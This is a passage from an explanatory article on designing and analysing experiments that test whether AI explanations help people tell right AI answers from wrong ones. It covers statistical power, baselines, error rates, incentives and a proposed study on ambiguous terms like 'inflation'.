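The differences in d′ are just as uncertain. Compared with no explanation, d′ was 0.38 higher with two-sided explanations and 0.42 higher with the trace, but each difference has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. So the data don't establish that either one improved discrimination, and they give no reason to credit only two-sided explanations with an improvement.

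A study needs far more judgements to detect a difference of 7.3 points reliably. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. The number of judgements of wrong answers each condition needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.542 × 0.458 + 0.469 × 0.531) / 0.073² ≈ 730

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. At four wrong answers per person, that is about 183 people per condition. This assumes that the judgements are independent, but one person's judgements tend to be alike, since some people accept nearly everything. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the researcher must multiply the number of people by 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3. Each condition then needs about 237 people, and the five conditions together need nearly 1,200.

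A second limit is that about half of the judgements of wrong answers in each condition concern the same two problems. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and two of those came with wrong answers. An unusually clear trace for one of these two could change the overall result for traces. Only using more problems can rule that out, so recruiting more people would not help.

Palod and colleagues compared each condition with the two-sided one in an appendix, using a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. People with no explanation had lower odds of judging an answer correctly (odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.032). People with one-sided explanations had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017). These two results are the best evidence for two-sided explanations.

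The tests don't support the word "only", though. The trace did as well as the two-sided explanation in the same regression (odds ratio 1.01, p = 0.933). No test compared the trace with no explanation, but the result would probably have been about as favourable to the trace. The two significant results are also among 12 tests of people's judgements, and neither has a p-value below about 0.004, the threshold under a strict correction for 12 tests.

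Another reason for caution is that the method of fitting the regression probably understated the uncertainty in the comparison between two-sided explanations and none. The regression gives an odds ratio of 0.72 with an interval from 0.53 to 0.97, which excludes 1. But the appendix also gives the simple difference in accuracy, which is 7.3 points with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, and that includes zero. With 192 judgements in each condition, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio in a logistic regression can't be smaller than √(4/192 + 4/192) = 0.204. The interval around 0.72 should therefore run at least from 0.48 to 1.07, which includes 1.

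To test discrimination directly, which none of these tests does, a researcher has to check whether the explanation raises acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. In a regression, this is the interaction between the condition and the correctness of the answer. The gap between the two acceptance rates was about 15 percentage points larger with two-sided explanations than with none. If that is the true difference, detecting it with 80% power would take about 350 judgements of right answers and 350 of wrong ones per condition. Planning around the 15-point difference is risky, because the largest difference in a small study is often an overestimate. It is safer to plan around the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

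Other studies show how to plan the analysis and sample size in advance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) registered four hypotheses beforehand, fitted one model to all the individual judgements, and tested each hypothesis as a planned comparison. It also reported separately how often people followed right advice and how often they overrode wrong advice. Before their experiment on argument graphs, Wang and colleagues calculated that they needed 171 people to detect a medium-sized effect with 90% power. They recruited 223, and 204 passed the attention checks.

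### Design choices that change the result

The baseline has to show people the AI's answer without an explanation, because the answer alone can have a large effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people working alone on visual puzzles got 24.6% right. With the AI's prediction they got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and explanations, heatmaps and probabilities did not clearly improve their results further. Comparing only unaided people with people who saw explained predictions would have made the whole improvement look like an effect of the explanation.

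A baseline can also show whether explanations make people rely more on correct predictions or on wrong ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people relied more on predictions that came with explanations, but that much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs confirmation.

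The explanations being compared should differ only in the feature being tested. Palod and colleagues used three models to write the four kinds of explanation, and they limited two-sided explanations to 500 words and one-sided ones to 250. Some of the differences between conditions may therefore be due to which model wrote the explanation or how long it was.

**The share of wrong answers.** Making half of the answers wrong is efficient because each participant then provides equal information about both acceptance rates. But most people meet a far lower error rate in everyday use, and the experiment with "Theta" showed that explanations that mainly persuade look better when errors are rare. In the worked case, people judged 58% of answers correctly with one-sided explanations and 60% with two-sided ones. If 90% of the answers had been right and people had behaved the same way, the figures would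 be 71% and 66%. One-sided explanations score higher once the model is right more than about 64% of the time.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes the same effect with a mathematical model. A tendency to accept the AI's answers improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when it is less accurate. A mixed set of right and wrong answers is still useful if the researcher reports the acceptance rate for each kind and recalculates accuracy for realistic error rates. But people may become less watchful when errors are rare, and the recalculation can't account for that.

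Studies that report only overall accuracy don't settle whether explanations improve judgement. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that among 20 volunteers answering 12 questions, explanations raised accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%. If the model was right on nearly all of those questions, the explanations could have raised accuracy just by persuading volunteers to accept its answers.

**What people already know.** The worked case was meant to show how people judge answers they can't verify, but some participants said they knew the answer to a problem immediately. With no explanation, they judged 80% of those answers correctly, compared with 47% for people who said they couldn't solve the problem. People who knew the answer were least accurate with two-sided explanations (62%), while those who thought they might solve the problem given more time were most accurate with them (64%). These groups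 are small, but the results suggest that the best explanation could depend on the participants.

The researchers also could not rule out that participants used outside tools. Explanations may help readers decide what to look up, but an experiment that does prevent people from looking things up can't show this benefit. A researcher interested in everyday use should add a condition with web search and record what people open.

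Giving people the relevant context does not guarantee that they use it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a crucial piece of information that the AI lacked, and the researchers told them so. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of decisions when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning.

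It also helps to ask people for their own answers first, as Wang and colleagues did for every puzzle. Otherwise, a researcher can't tell whether people accepted an answer because of the explanation or because they already believed it. In the worked case, only people who claimed to know the answer gave their own.

**Incentives.** Participants in the worked case received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, and saw an on-screen reminder that a wrong judgement would cost them the 25 cents. Accepting a wrong answer cost as much as rejecting a right one, so participants earned more on average by accepting any answer that was more than 50% likely to be right. Outside the laboratory, one mistake is usually worse than the other. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, accepting is the better choice only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

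The best threshold depends on the payoffs as well as the error rate. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains this for people who work with automated warnings and classifiers. Wang and colleagues paid 20 cents for most correct answers, but 70 cents for correct answers on two puzzles where the AI was wrong. Such extra pay can encourage doubt only if people know about it, and an experiment that uses it may find less overreliance than occurs in ordinary use.

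After each judgement, participants in the worked case said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said it had for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces. The one-sided explanations got the highest rating even though they led people to accept the most wrong answers. People who saw the traces judged the answers as accurately as anyone, despite giving the traces the lowest rating.

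The published percentages make it possible to work out how people judged the answers whose explanations they found helpful or unhelpful:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, rated helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Trace, rated unhelpful | 53% | 22% |
| Two-sided, rated helpful | 73% | 45% |
| Two-sided, rated unhelpful | 52% | 50% |

When people found the trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer. Almost all of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from the traces they found unhelpful. Perhaps a confusing trace is a sign of a wrong answer, and readers took it as one. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong. The pattern was the opposite with two-sided explanations. Each row is based on 53 to 139 judgements, so the details are uncertain.

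Ratings of trust can also mislead. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers planted errors in a model's reasoning, and people who reported more trust found fewer of them. Planting errors, as Lim and colleagues also did, lets a researcher check whether people reject an answer for the right reason. If participants also give their confidence as a percentage, the researcher can calculate the expected calibration error, which isn't possible with the seven-point scale in the worked case.

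### An experiment on ambiguity

None of this tests whether an explanation helps when a word has several close meanings. An experiment could test this by varying both whether the question specifies the meaning and whether the explanation states the meaning it uses.

Suppose participants read about a tenant whose rent goes up by as much as the whole basket of US consumer goods rose in price over the 12 months to July 2022. They then see a question to a chatbot in one of two versions:

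- **Vague:** "What was inflation in July 2022?"
- **Specified:** "By what percentage did US consumer prices, including food and energy, rise from July 2021 to July 2022?"

The chatbot answers either 8.5%, the figure the tenant needs, or 5.9%, which leaves out food and energy. Its explanation mentions the official price index and the 12-month period. In half the cases, it also states which sense of "inflation" the figure uses, for example "This figure excludes food and energy". In the other half, a neutral sentence of the same length replaces that statement, because a longer explanation can raise confidence by itself. Participants decide whether the tenant can use the figure for her rent, and earn money for deciding correctly.

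The table gives invented rates at which people might accept the wrong figure, according to four views of what goes wrong:

| View | Vague question, sense not stated | Vague question, sense stated | Specified question, sense not stated | Specified question, sense stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague questions hide the error | 60% | 60% | 35% | 35% |
| Stating the sense exposes the error | 60% | 35% | 60% | 35% |
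| Readers need both senses in front of them | 60% | 60% | 60% | 35% |
| Stating the sense merely persuades | 60% | 70% | 60% | 70% |

Under the first three views, people should accept the right figure at about the same rate, say 75%, so d′ rises wherever they accept the wrong figure less often. Under the fourth, they should accept the right figure more often too, perhaps 83% of the time when the explanation states the sense. d′ then stays at about 0.4 and only the bias changes.

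The first pattern would support rewriting the question before asking it. The second would give developers a reason to make chatbots state the sense they use. The third would mean that stating the sense helps only when the user has already specified the one she wants, so neither remedy would work alone.

One item about inflation isn't enough, for the same reason that two wrong answers weren't enough in the worked case. The researcher could add questions about "average pay", which can be a mean or a median, or about distances in "miles", which can be land miles or nautical miles. Each person might judge 16 items, half with wrong answers, and see both vague and specified questions. But each person should see only one kind of explanation, because seeing a few that state which sense of a term they use could teach people to look for the sense in every item.

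The third pattern is the hardest to establish, because it depends on a difference between differences. Suppose stating the sense lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points more for specified questions than for vague ones. To detect this with 80% power, the experiment needs about 770 judgements of wrong answers in each of the four cells. If each person judges four wrong answers to vague questions and four to specified ones, that requires about 385 people. A person's general readiness to accept answers matters less here than in the worked case, because it affects her judgements on both kinds of question similarly.

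The scenario also tells participants which figure the tenant needs, which many users don't know. If participants still accept the 5.9%, users without that information will probably do no better. If they reject it, the researcher should repeat the experiment with people who have to work out from the lease which kind of inflation it refers to.
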